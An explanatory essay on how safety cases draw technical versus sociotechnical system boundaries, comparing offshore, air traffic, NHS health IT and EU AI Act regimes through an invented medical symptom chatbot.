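# Technical and Sociotechnical System Boundaries in Safety Cases

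## What a safety case claims and what it treats as the system

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Companies and public bodies write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, self-driving cars and military equipment, usually before a decision on whether to build, buy, license or operate them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending the practice to the most capable general-purpose AI models and traces its origins to the energy, petrochemical and transport industries. Safety in those industries used to mean following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to assess their own systems as a whole. Under a safety case, the developer must show that the system is acceptably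 safe, and the reviewer starts by presuming that it is unsafe. Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical research on whether this works better, though most practitioners think safety cases are effective.

The best-known definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the standard its contractors work to. It defines a safety case as an argument and a body of evidence that together make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a product, service or system is safe for a given application in a given environment. "Safe" means free from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, so some risk can remain.

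The definition has four parts: a claim, an argument, evidence and context. For a ship's winch, one of the ministry's own examples of a product, the claim might be that the winch is acceptably safe for lifting stores aboard in harbour. The argument is that the maker has identified the ways the winch could hurt someone and dealt with each one. The evidence consists of test reports, calculations and inspection records. Most problems with boundaries start in the context, which is the set of assumptions about the setting on which the claim depends, such as the size of the loads, the state of the sea and the skill of the crew.

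A safety case can run to thousands of pages, so people who talk about "the safety case" often mean a summary. The ministry's guidance for its procurement teams, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), distinguishes the case, which is the whole body of argument and evidence, from the report, which summarizes the case at one moment. The report has to describe the system well enough for a reader to see what the case covers.

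### System, boundary, loss and hazard

The claim is about "a system", and someone has to choose what that system includes. The Ministry of Defence defines a system as a combination of elements, with defined boundaries, that people use together in a defined operating environment for some purpose. The elements may include personnel, procedures, tools, facilities and data "as appropriate", which leaves open whether the winch's crew belongs to the system. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, who wrote a widely used handbook on hazard analysis, say that "A system is an abstraction conceived by the analyst" (Leveson and Thomas (2018)). Nothing in the harbour marks a boundary between the winch, the ship, the sailors and the navy that trained them, so someone has to draw one.

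The system boundary separates what the safety case covers from what the analyst treats as environment. The environment is everything outside the boundary that can still affect whether harm occurs. It includes people, companies and laws if the analyst has left them outside, although engineers tend to take the word to mean weather, heat and vibration.

Two more terms, loss and hazard, depend on the line. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as death or injury. Leveson and Thomas leave it to the stakeholders to name their losses, and advise analysts to record any they exclude. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some worst-case environment. In their example of a nuclear power plant, whether people die after a release of radioactive material depends on the release itself, how near the city is and where the wind is blowing. The release is the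 hazard because the engineers can control it, whereas they cannot control the wind and may have had no say over where the city is. It is still a hazard when the wind blows away from the city and nobody is harmed.

The ministry defines a hazard more loosely, as any item, event, activity or situation that could cause harm. Leveson and Thomas's definition is more useful for thinking about boundaries because it makes a hazard a state *of the system*, so moving the boundary changes what can count as a hazard. They advise drawing the boundary around what the designers have some control over.

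### What the line does inside an argument

A boundary first determines which hazards must be identified. The Ministry of Defence requires a contractor to identify all hazards "within the scope of analysis". The contract sets that scope, which may be wider or narrower than the equipment the contractor delivers. A firm hired only to maintain a product may have to analyse only that maintenance. The safety case covers the hazards whose risk the contractor can assess. Faults whose consequences the contractor cannot judge go into a separate file for whoever fits the product into a larger system.

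Part two of *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the ministry's companion guidance, notes that a contractor can foresee without help that a hand might get caught in a winch, while other hazards depend on how the navy uses the equipment. To find those, the contractor needs the customer to explain the intended use.

Leveson and Thomas describe a rental firm on the coast of Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. People in that region travel by car ferry, and the device disabled the cars on deck because the ferries moved them with their engines off. Ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Every car had worked as its designers intended, but an analyst who drew the system boundary around the car would have had little reason to consider ferries.

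The boundary also determines which facts need evidence. Suppose the winch is safe only when a trained crew operates it. If the crew is inside the boundary, "the crew is trained" is a claim, and the author has to support it with training records, exercises or observations of people at work. The author can state it as an assumption if the crew is outside. ASEMS lists numbers of personnel, training levels and operating environment among the assumptions a report might state, though another author might have chosen to argue for them.

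Many authors draw their argument as a diagram, using a notation set out in the SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The notation has a separate symbol for assumptions. Adelard, which makes software for such diagrams, defines an assumption as "a supporting proposition that does not have support in this argument", and adds that another party may deal with it. Arguments often include a neighbouring system as an assumption. ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* gives a pattern in which the claim is that System A operates safely, given that System B is in a certain configuration.

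"Given that" is the important phrase. A safety case with assumptions is a conditional, and its conclusion is only that the system is acceptably safe *if* the assumptions hold. Elementary probability shows what the condition leaves out. Write A for "the assumptions hold". Then

P(harm) = P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(harm | not A) × P(not A)

The evidence inside the boundary bears on P(harm | A), the probability of harm when the assumptions hold. The safety case offers no evidence on the second product, which is the probability that the assumptions fail multiplied by the probability of harm when they do. By drawing the boundary more tightly, an author can move a troublesome risk from the first product into the second. This makes the argument shorter and cleaner, but the total probability of harm stays the same because nothing in the harbour has changed.

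Assumptions are still legitimate, since every argument has to stop somewhere and a contractor who makes winches cannot prove things about the whole navy. But an unchecked assumption leaves a risk unmanaged, so ASEMS is right to tie the strength of the safety claim to how realistic and credible the assumptions are, and to ask that people with direct knowledge of the subject agree to any that evidence cannot replace.

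In defence procurement, the Ministry of Defence requires contractors to record what they assume about neighbouring systems and what others may assume about theirs, and then to reconcile the two. It concedes that this "will not be infallible". An earlier edition, the ministry's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), had a stricter rule for hazards outside a contractor's control, which the contractor could drop from its own argument only by passing them to someone else. The contractor had to enter each hazard in a running log and notify the ministry's responsible officer. The entry stayed open until that officer, or whoever owned the hazard, confirmed that the risk was low enough.

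That works because the ministry oversees all its contractors, and the 2023 standard keeps a named person there accountable for the risk to life. A company that sells software to the public may have no such customer overseeing it. It can list "users will read the warning" as an assumption, and there may be no one whose job is to find out whether they do.

### Where "sociotechnical" comes from

The term "sociotechnical" goes back to researchers at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, who argued before engineers did that people belong inside the system. Around 1950, they studied British coal mines as machinery changed the work. *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting* (Trist and Bamforth, 1951) describes how the mechanised longwall method broke up the small, self-organised groups in which miners had worked. Much of what had kept the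 work productive and safe was lost with those groups. Although the machinery was better equipment, the researchers concluded that the machinery and the working group should be studied and designed together. They and their colleagues later applied the idea elsewhere, including in the Indian textile industry.

The word has since spread well beyond mines. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) applies it to generative AI, where it means models, people and institutions that shape one another, although Johnson is more concerned with values than with accidents. In Leveson's accident model, STAMP, accidents are failures to control a whole sociotechnical system. In a safety case, a technical boundary encloses only hardware, software and models, while a sociotechnical boundary also encloses people, organisations or institutions.

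### Five candidate boundaries and an invented chatbot

This section uses an invented medical chatbot for the public as an example. A person types in symptoms, and the chatbot returns text on what they may mean and whether to seek care. Health services are exploring similar products. The example's figures come from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues with 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios. They randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a comparison group, and asked them to identify the condition and choose what to do about it.

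Someone writing a safety case for the chatbot could choose from at least five system boundaries, each enclosing everything inside the previous one.

| Boundary | What it would enclose | One thing the author would then assume |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The trained language model alone, with text going in and text coming out. | The surrounding software passes on the user's words unaltered. |
| The technical system | The model and the software around it, such as the screens, the standing instructions and a filter that brings up the emergency number when certain words appear. | Users describe their symptoms fully and understand the reply. |
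| The system in use, with operators and users | The technical system, the people who type in symptoms and act on the reply, and any staff who monitor the conversations. | The company tests every update before release. |
| The organisations and regulators | The system in use, the company that builds the chatbot, the health service that offers it and the regulator that allows it. | Clinics have room for the extra patients. |
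| The affected society | All of these and the people who never open the chatbot but live with its effects, such as patients who wait longer because more users turn up at the clinic. | The illnesses in circulation stay roughly the same. |

The first two boundaries are technical and the other three are sociotechnical. Even the widest excludes some relevant factors, such as a new epidemic that could change what a cough probably indicates.

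Suppose a man with a sudden, violent headache types "bad headache since lunch" and leaves out his stiff neck. The chatbot gives sensible advice about ordinary headaches, he goes to bed, and by morning he is gravely ill. If the system boundary encloses only the model, there was no hazard, because the output was a good answer to the input and the missing symptom breached an assumption. If the boundary encloses the technical system, an analyst could at least list a hazard such as "the conversation ends before any question about warning signs" and test the software for it. The obvious hazard, that a person with an urgent condition believes it can wait, is a state of the system only if the boundary includes the man. Evidence about that hazard has to come from observing what people decide after using the chatbot, and grading more model answers can't provide it.

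Accounting for the opposite error, too much caution, requires an even wider system boundary. A chatbot that sent every user with a headache to hospital would do well on the man's case, and each user would be slightly safer. But other patients would be harmed by waiting longer for care, and a safety case that drew its boundary around the system in use would leave them out.

Real boundaries seldom form five neatly nested rings. A health service that buys its model from a developer might include its own nurses, complaints desk and patients in the system, but leave out the model's training and rely on the developer to vouch for it. This boundary would be sociotechnical but would lack an inner ring, and the health service's argument would have to assume that nothing had gone wrong in training.

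## What existing regulations require the safety case to cover

Laws or industry standards usually set the minimum that a safety case must cover, and this minimum varies a great deal between industries. An oil company operating in British waters has to show that its management is adequate, including its management of subcontractors. A company that sells a high-risk AI system in the European Union has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design and development, or through the technical information it supplies.

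Some of the rules compared here don't use the term "safety case", but they still require someone to look for ways a system could cause harm, deal with them and document the result, which is most of the work of writing a safety case.

### Offshore installations

Britain began to require safety cases offshore after Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, exploded in July 1988, killing 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed its safety valve, so permits and handovers had failed as well as pipework. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended safety cases in 1990, and the government made them a legal requirement in 1992. It replaced the rules in 2005 and again in 2015, the second time to implement an EU directive that followed the Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. *IN 1278*, a notice from the marine contractors'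 trade association IMCA, told members that the main principles had not changed.

Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, a company may not operate a production installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The operator must normally submit the case at least six months before starting work. Among other things, the case must demonstrate that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the risks and taken suitable measures to control them.

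The case must also demonstrate that the operator's management system is adequate. The Regulations define a management system as the organisation and arrangements that a person sets up to run their undertaking, which covers far more than a safety department. The operator must show that it manages contractors and subcontractors satisfactorily. IMCA warned its members that oil companies might want more information about contractors' vessels for their own safety cases. The operator must also show that it has arrangements for auditing the management system. The auditor may be an employee but must be independent enough of the system to judge it objectively.

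The operator must write a policy on preventing major accidents. A schedule to the Regulations requires the policy to cover the responsibilities of company officers, senior managers' role in command and control, and measures for building a strong safety culture.

The safety case has a wide but limited scope. The operator answers for compliance only "in respect of matters within the duty holder's control". The duty holder is the operator or, for installations that do not produce oil or gas, the owner. The definition of a major accident mostly concerns death or serious injury to people on the installation or working in connection with it. The wider public is covered mainly through environmental damage. Oil and Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case* describes protecting the workforce as the primary aim of the Regulations and protecting the sea and coastal economies as a further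 aim.

The regulator is outside the boundary too. The 2015 Regulations require the company that holds the extraction licence to make sure its operator is capable, and they require the regulator to tell the licensing authority if an operator is no longer capable. But the operator does not have to argue in its safety case that the licence holder or the regulator will perform these legal duties.

### Air traffic management

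*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017) governs the organisations that direct air traffic in Europe. It calls the system a "functional system", a combination of procedures, people (e.g. controllers) and equipment (e.g. radar) that together perform a function such as keeping aircraft apart.

An air traffic services provider must carry out a safety assessment when it changes its functional system. If a control centre buys a new radar display, the assessment must cover the display, any new working procedures, the controllers who will use it, and how all of these interact with whatever stays the same. The boundary required by law is therefore clearly sociotechnical. The provider must also support its conclusion with a documented argument.

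Because a change triggers the assessment, the boundary is also limited in time. If controllers gradually stop following a procedure, nobody has decided to change anything, so nobody has a reason to start a new assessment. The provider has to catch the problem through other duties, such as its general obligation to run a safety management system. The regulation's human factors section adds rules on controllers' stress, fatigue, rosters and use of psychoactive substances.

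Equipment makers have a narrower task. The questioner in *FAQ n.139190* from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, assumed that certifying a device's compliance ends before the device is integrated into the provider's system, and that the integration counts as a change to the functional system. EASA agreed that the integration should be assessed as part of that change. The maker can therefore use a technical boundary, because a named organisation is responsible for what happens when people use the device.

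### Health IT in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) makes a similar division with two standards. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals, surgeries and other care organisations that deploy it. Patient Safety Learning's *NHS England review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* notes that compliance is required under the Health and Social Care Act 2012.

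According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a manufacturer must manage clinical risk through a proportionate process, maintain safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer. The care organisation must then manage the risks of deployment and use. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* states that both parties must carry out a risk assessment, so a hospital cannot just reuse the manufacturer's assessment.

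For example, the manufacturer of software for prescribing drugs can test whether the software calculates the right dose and displays a warning about allergies. The manufacturer cannot know whether nurses on a particular ward share a login, or what they do when the network fails. The hospital can find out, and the answers belong in its own assessment.

The standards may soon change. NHS England held a public consultation on both from 29 June to 11 September 2026 and promised in its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that the responses would inform a revision. The Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional network for safety engineers, gave AI, interconnected systems and new ways of sharing data as reasons for the review. Interconnected systems are difficult for a scheme that divides the safety case between the manufacturer and the deploying organisation, because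 a problem can arise between two manufacturers' products, as it did between the rental cars and the ferries.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Some are products, or safety parts of products, that other EU laws already regulate and that an outside body must assess before sale, including many medical devices. Others are used for sensitive purposes that the Act lists, such as credit scoring. Under the Act, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally, so a person who uses a chatbot at home is neither.

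The European Commission's *Article 9* (official text, current to 27 July 2026) requires providers to run a risk management system throughout the AI system's life. They must consider foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in intended use and under foreseeable misuse, and must judge the remaining risk acceptable. But paragraph 3 limits these requirements to risks that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through the system's development or design, or by providing adequate technical information.

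It would be easy to read that restriction as a technical boundary that shuts people out, but it sorts risks by what the provider can do about them. The invented symptom chatbot illustrates the difference:

- The chatbot never asks about a stiff neck. The provider can redesign the conversation, so the risk is inside.
- Users with urgent symptoms take a cautious reply to mean that they can wait. The harm depends on human judgement, but the provider can change the wording and test it on people, so this risk is inside too.
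- The chatbot sends so many people with mild symptoms to clinics that other patients wait longer. The provider can adjust how readily it recommends a visit, so there is a good argument that at least part of the risk is inside.
- The chatbot correctly tells someone to see a doctor tonight, but the local clinic closes at five. Neither design nor information will open the clinic, so most of this risk is outside.

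Article 9 requires providers to consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of the deployer, and the context in which the system will probably operate. They may also have to offer deployers training. A provider that tested only its model's answers and ignored the people reading them would therefore be interpreting paragraph 3 in its own favour. The word "reasonably" there leaves room for dispute, particularly over changes that would reduce a risk but make the product less useful. A separate article, on quality management, covers the provider's own organisation.

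Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most of the systems on the list of sensitive uses. Anyone who deploys AI for credit scoring, or for pricing life and health insurance, must do the same. The assessment describes the process in which the deployer will use the system, how long and how often they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect and how it might harm them. It also covers human oversight, internal governance and complaints. The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority.

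Article 27 reaches further into organisations and society than Article 9, and it has no equivalent of Article 9(3) to exclude risks the deployer cannot reduce. It is weaker in one respect, because it only requires the deployer to describe the risks and what it would do if they materialised, whereas Article 9 requires the provider to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. A deployer could therefore complete the assessment without arguing that its use of the system was safe enough.

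Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other laws regulate. Article 27 covers only listed uses, so it applies from the earlier date. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

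The amending law may also reduce what Article 9 requires for some products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and product law may then take precedence over the Act's own requirements.

### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

A company that makes only a model, which others build into products, comes under another part of the Act. Its duties have applied since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet them. The code's chapter on safety and security is for makers of the most capable models and covers "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to areas such as public health, public security or society as a whole.

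The code's recitals commit signatories to considering, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software that others may build the model into and the computing power available when it runs, because both affect what the model can do and how well its safeguards work.

The code also covers the company itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), a legal analysis, examines a commitment on who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. The company has to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It also has to give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The analysis traces these measures to good practice in other safety-critical industries,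 and they look much like the offshore rules on management. The main gap is that the code assigns these responsibilities only within the company that makes the model, and none to the hospital or software firm that uses it.

### Why the boundaries differ

The table compares the regimes using the five candidate boundaries. For the older regimes, "the model" stands for any single component, such as a valve or a radar.

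| Regime | The model | The technical system | The system in use | The organisations and regulators | The affected society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK offshore Regulations | Inside | Inside | Inside, with contractors | Operator's management inside, regulator outside | Mainly through environmental damage |
| EU air traffic regulation | Inside when it changes | Inside when it changes | Inside when it changes | Provider's management under separate duties, regulator outside | Outside |
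| DCB0129, for manufacturers | Inside | Inside | As far as the manufacturer can foresee | Manufacturer's own risk process | Outside |
| DCB0160, for care organisations | Largely taken from the manufacturer | Inside, as installed | Inside | Care organisation's own risk process | Its own patients |
| AI Act, Article 9, for providers | Inside | Inside | Only risks the provider can reasonably reduce | Provider's quality management under a separate article | Only risks the provider can reasonably reduce |
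| AI Act, Article 27, for deployers | Taken from the provider's information | Taken from the provider's information | Inside, for effects on rights | Deployer's governance and complaints | Groups the use is likely to affect |
| EU code of practice, for model makers | Inside | As far as the maker can foresee | As far as the maker can foresee | Maker's own risk management | Large-scale harms only |

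These regimes all require a company to examine itself or its product, but none includes the regulator in the system boundary. They leave parliaments, courts and auditors to determine whether anyone competent will read the company's findings.

Otherwise, the rules differ mainly because some responsible parties control more than others. The offshore rules and Article 9 both base the system boundary largely on control, as Leveson and Thomas do. An offshore operator hires the crew, writes the procedures, chooses the contractors and can stop production, so its system includes nearly everything on the platform. An AI provider may sell to thousands of customers it never meets, so its system is much smaller, although the people outside it can do just as much to cause or prevent harm.

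Licensing also gives a regulator a continuing reason to examine a company's management and the power to insist on changes, because an oil company or an air traffic provider needs official permission to operate and can lose it. Product law, by contrast, mostly applies when a product is sold. The European Union's AI Act is largely product law, and one of its stated aims is to improve the internal market, so that a company can sell the same system in every member state. To serve that aim, a rule must be one that a provider can satisfy without knowing which hospital will buy the system.

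Accidents explain part of the rest. After Piper Alpha, it would have been hard to defend a safety case that left out permits, shift handovers and contractors. The recitals of the European air traffic regulation refer instead to the experience of providers and authorities and to bringing scattered requirements together. No single disaster prompted the AI Act, so legislators had to guess which risks would matter, without an inquiry report to show which parts of an organisation would fail.

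### Which rules would reach the symptom chatbot

Suppose the invented company offers its chatbot to the public in the EU. The chatbot would probably count as a medical device because it tells people what their symptoms may mean. *European Commission offers draft guidance on risk classification* (2026), a note from the law firm Osborne Clarke, explains that emergency triage tools that qualify as medical devices must comply with both the medical device rules and the AI Act. If the device rules required an outside body to assess the chatbot, Article 9 would apply from August 2028, subject to any limits the Commission sets. The company would have to deal with misleading replies and probably excessive referrals, but could leave out the clinic's opening hours.

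Article 27, which requires a fundamental rights assessment, would not apply to a chatbot that was high-risk only because it was a medical device, but it could apply to a simpler one. The European Commission's page of examples, *Essential Services*, includes among the listed high-risk uses a chatbot that judges how urgent a contact with emergency mental health services is but makes no clinical assessment or diagnosis. From December 2027, a public health service that deployed this chatbot would have to carry out the assessment.

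Oddly, the chatbot that offers medical opinions could therefore get less scrutiny of its wider setting than the one that only sorts a queue. The amending law may offer a way round this, because it provides for systems that are both regulated products and on the list. A lawyer could argue that a diagnostic chatbot used for emergency triage belongs in both groups.

In England, what the safety case must cover depends on who offers the chatbot. If an NHS hospital adopted it, the company would need to satisfy DCB0129 and the hospital DCB0160. The hospital's assessment should include the man at home with the violent headache, because his misunderstanding is a risk of the service it provides. The hospital could also treat longer waits as a hazard to its own patients. Overcrowding at a neighbouring hospital would be harder to include, because another organisation runs that hospital. If the company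 offered the chatbot directly to the public, no care organisation would be deploying it, so nobody would have to write the DCB0160 assessment. The company would then be subject mainly to medical device law, which governs the product.

The maker of the underlying language model might have signed the EU code, but the code addresses systemic risks, and one person's bad advice about a headache is not a systemic risk. A duty in the European Union's amending law would help the chatbot company more. It requires a firm that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The provider can then rely on more than an assumption about how the model behaves.

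If a health service instead turned a general-purpose chatbot into a symptom checker itself, it could legally become the provider, with all the duties of Article 9. The original company would normally have to share documentation and known failures, and give access for testing. However, it can avoid those obligations by clearly specifying that its chatbot must not be turned into a high-risk system. The health service would then be responsible for a product whose inner workings it had little means of examining.

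## Reasons for a narrow or a wide boundary

Regulations set a minimum boundary, and a safety case can always go beyond it. The company behind the hypothetical symptom chatbot might draw the boundary at the user who reads the reply, or extend it to the clinic, the ambulance service and the regulator. At least three tests can help decide where to draw it. The control test is based on what the designers can influence, the causal test on what leads to harm, and boundary critique, a method from social planning, on who has a say. They give the same answer for some parts of the chatbot's surroundings and different answers for others.

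### What the designers can control

Leveson and Thomas include in the system whatever its designers have some control over. Their reason is practical, since safety engineering aims to eliminate hazards or reduce their effects, and engineers can only do that to things they can influence. In their nuclear plant example, better valves or a stronger containment building could make a release less likely, so the release is inside the system boundary. The wind is outside because the designers cannot control it.

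Under Leveson and Thomas's worst-case definition of a hazard, the engineers must still assume that the wind is blowing towards the city. They cannot justify a leaky valve with weather records showing that the wind usually blows out to sea. Many safety cases instead assume a favourable environment, such as a trained crew or a user who reads the warning. An author who applies the control test as Leveson and Thomas intend has much less to gain from leaving things outside the system boundary.

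The city is a harder case. Leveson and Thomas say only that engineers "may not be able to" control its location. Engineers can't control it once the plant exists, but a utility that is still choosing a site can decide how far from the city to build, so for that utility the distance is inside the boundary. The result of the test therefore depends on who applies it and when.

The boundary also depends on what counts as control. Leveson and Thomas use the word broadly, to cover interlocks, maintenance procedures, culture, insurance, the courts and people's self-interest. They don't say how much control is enough to put something inside the boundary. If influence counts, a large company has some control over almost anything, including the laws it must obey.

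### What leads to the loss

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for AI from past disasters. It describes an approach in which analysts include as much of a system's development, operation and management as they need to assess how the losses in question could occur.

To apply this test, an analyst starts from a loss and works backwards through its causes. Suppose the man with the violent headache dies after staying in bed because the chatbot's reply reassured him. The chatbot had not asked about a stiff neck because a product team had cut the question. The team had noticed that users abandoned long conversations, and its bonuses depended on finished conversations. The bonus scheme is therefore part of the system, although testing the software would not reveal it.

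One difficulty is that a chain of causes has no natural end. Investors influence the bonus scheme, and interest rates influence the investors. A sensible analyst stops when a more distant cause would no longer help predict or prevent the loss, but two analysts could reasonably stop in different places. Kroll and colleagues themselves describe the boundary between a system and its environment as "often fungible and resistant to firm definition".

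The other difficulty with the causal test is that someone has to define the losses first. If the company lists only harm to its own users, the analyst will never trace how the system could harm a non-user who is waiting for an ambulance. Kroll and colleagues want to open these definitions to democratic discussion, and the causal test cannot replace that discussion.

### Who has a say

The social scientist Werner Ulrich (2022), in *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics*, explains a method he developed in the 1980s for examining such choices. It consists of twelve questions in four groups:

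- **Motivation:** who benefits, what the purpose is, and what counts as an improvement.
- **Power:** who decides, which conditions of success they control, and which they do not.
- **Knowledge:** who counts as an expert, what expertise is relevant, and what people rely on as a guarantee of success.
- **Legitimacy:** who speaks for people whom the system affects but who take no part in it, what freedom those people have from the planners' view of things, and how to reconcile different views of what an improvement would be.

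Each question has an "is" form and an "ought" form. For example, the people who count as experts on the chatbot might be software engineers and two doctors, while those who ought to count might include ambulance dispatchers and patients with poor English. When the two answers differ, somebody should discuss the boundary.

Ulrich and Reynolds (2020) argue in *Critical Systems Heuristics* that every analysis is selective, and that when people act on it, its selections serve some people better than others. One of their projects in Guyana involved the Makushi, an indigenous people affected by many land-use projects in which they had no direct involvement. The researchers explored how the method's boundary questions could help such communities take part in planning that had relied mainly on scientific and technical experts.

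Ulrich's questions about power differ most from the control test. Leveson and Thomas take the designers' control as given and draw the boundary around what they control. Ulrich also asks which conditions of success the decision-makers *should not* control. A chatbot company that could control its regulator would pass the regulator's checks more easily, but the checks would be less useful.

Boundary critique is not an argument for including everything. Ulrich and Reynolds oppose "all holistic pretensions", and Ulrich denies that any method can find the right boundary. He regards the choice as a question of legitimacy rather than validity. This does not help an author who must choose a boundary under a deadline, but answering the questions in boundary critique would at least record whom the author left out.

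### Applying the tests to the chatbot

The table applies the tests to five elements of the invented example, with the company as the designer. The last column gives a question that boundary critique would prompt, because boundary critique does not sort elements into inside and outside.

| Element | Control test | Causal test | A question from boundary critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning text | Inside, because the company writes it | Inside, because a user who misreads it may stay at home | Did anyone with poor English or poor eyesight help to write it? |
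| The user's way of describing symptoms | Partly inside, because the company can ask follow-up questions | Inside, because a missing symptom can lead to wrong advice | Do the designers treat users' own words as knowledge or as bad input? |
| Ambulance capacity | Outside, but the demand that the chatbot creates is inside | Inside, if a delay could kill a user or another patient | Who speaks for patients who never used the chatbot? |
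| The regulator | Outside | Inside, if weak oversight could let a dangerous update through | Whose interests does the regulator hear about, and from whom? |
| Rival chatbots | Outside | Inside only where they contribute to a loss, for example by prompting a rushed release | Who gains if the company launches first? |

The warning text and at least part of the user's behaviour fall inside the boundary under both the control test and the causal test. A boundary around the language model alone therefore fails both tests, and even someone who favours a narrow boundary should include the user.

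The reasons for a narrow boundary and a wide one conflict over ambulance capacity. Under the control test, the company would treat slow ambulances as part of a worst-case environment and make the chatbot recommend an ambulance earlier, to leave more time. That would increase demand for ambulances and make them slower still. Ambulance queues, unlike the wind around a nuclear plant, respond to the design of the system being assessed. The company should at least include the demand it creates, and it needs information about capacity to judge the effect of that demand.

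Under the control test, the regulator is outside the boundary because the company does not control it. But the regulator controls the company, and Leveson and Thomas tell companies in regulated industries to include their regulators when they model who controls what. An analyst can study how the regulator might fail without the company having to promise that it won't.

The case for including the rival chatbots is the weakest, and they can usually stay outside the boundary. If a competitor's launch tempts the company to skip two weeks of testing, the company still makes that decision, and any of the criteria for inclusion would put the decision inside the boundary.

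### Who counts as the designer

The table would look different if several organisations shared control, as they often do. Suppose one firm makes the language model, the company builds the chatbot, and a health service offers it to patients and runs the ambulances. Ambulance capacity would then be inside the health service's system boundary but outside those of the two firms.

Some risks might fall outside every organisation's boundary. For example, suppose the model maker releases a version with a calmer tone, the company shortens the replies to fit a phone screen, and the health service asks for borderline cases to go to a pharmacist instead of a doctor. Each change is reasonable by itself, but together they produce a short, soothing message that sends a seriously ill person to a pharmacy. Each organisation could apply the control test to its own part and find nothing wrong.

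*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why the organisation at the end of such a chain may not notice either. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons. They may not realise that they have created a risk, or the risk may arise only when someone combines their products. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. This is better than dividing it by control alone. The model maker cannot change the health service's referral rules, but if it knows that its new version reassures people more, it should have to tell the others.

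The problem is easier when a company uses its own product. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyses an imaginary frontier AI developer that uses its own models internally, with access to its code and infrastructure. The system boundary is the edge of the developer's organisation. The system is sociotechnical because it includes staff and management as well as models, but everything inside it still belongs to one company. A boundary around the chatbot company's organisation would leave out its users and the ambulances.

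When control is divided among organisations, they should apply the control test to themselves as a group and then agree who is responsible for what. The health service seems the natural coordinator, since it chose the chatbot and can find out what happens to the patients. The two firms would need to share information with it that they might prefer to keep private.

### The case for a narrow boundary

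A safety case with a narrow boundary might claim that the chatbot asks about a stiff neck whenever a user reports a sudden, severe headache. The team that designs the conversations owns this claim, and a tester can check it with a few thousand simulated conversations. If it is false, the team knows what to fix. A wider boundary might add the claim that the chatbot does not increase deaths in the region. This claim matters more, but nobody at the company could promise it. Checking it might take years, and researchers would have to separate the chatbot's effects from those of influenza and staff shortages.

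Evidence that others can check is valuable in itself. SUBSAFE, the US Navy's safety programme for submarines, certifies a system only on "objective quality evidence", which means verifiable facts from observations, measurements or tests. Leveson and Thomas, who consider the programme very successful, explain that it excludes estimates of how likely an accident is because verifying them would take many years. Many claims about organisations and society are also predictions that would take years to verify. Kroll and colleagues, who favour a wide view, accept that narrowly framed solutions are easier to evaluate with numbers.

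A narrow analysis can also be finished. A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might interact, so ten parts have 45 pairs and forty have 780. Many accidents involve more than two parts, and the number of larger groups grows much faster. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, consider it infeasible to document and link every decision by developers, suppliers, managers, investors and regulators that could affect the safety of an AI system. An author who tries to do this may run out of time before examining the most important parts.

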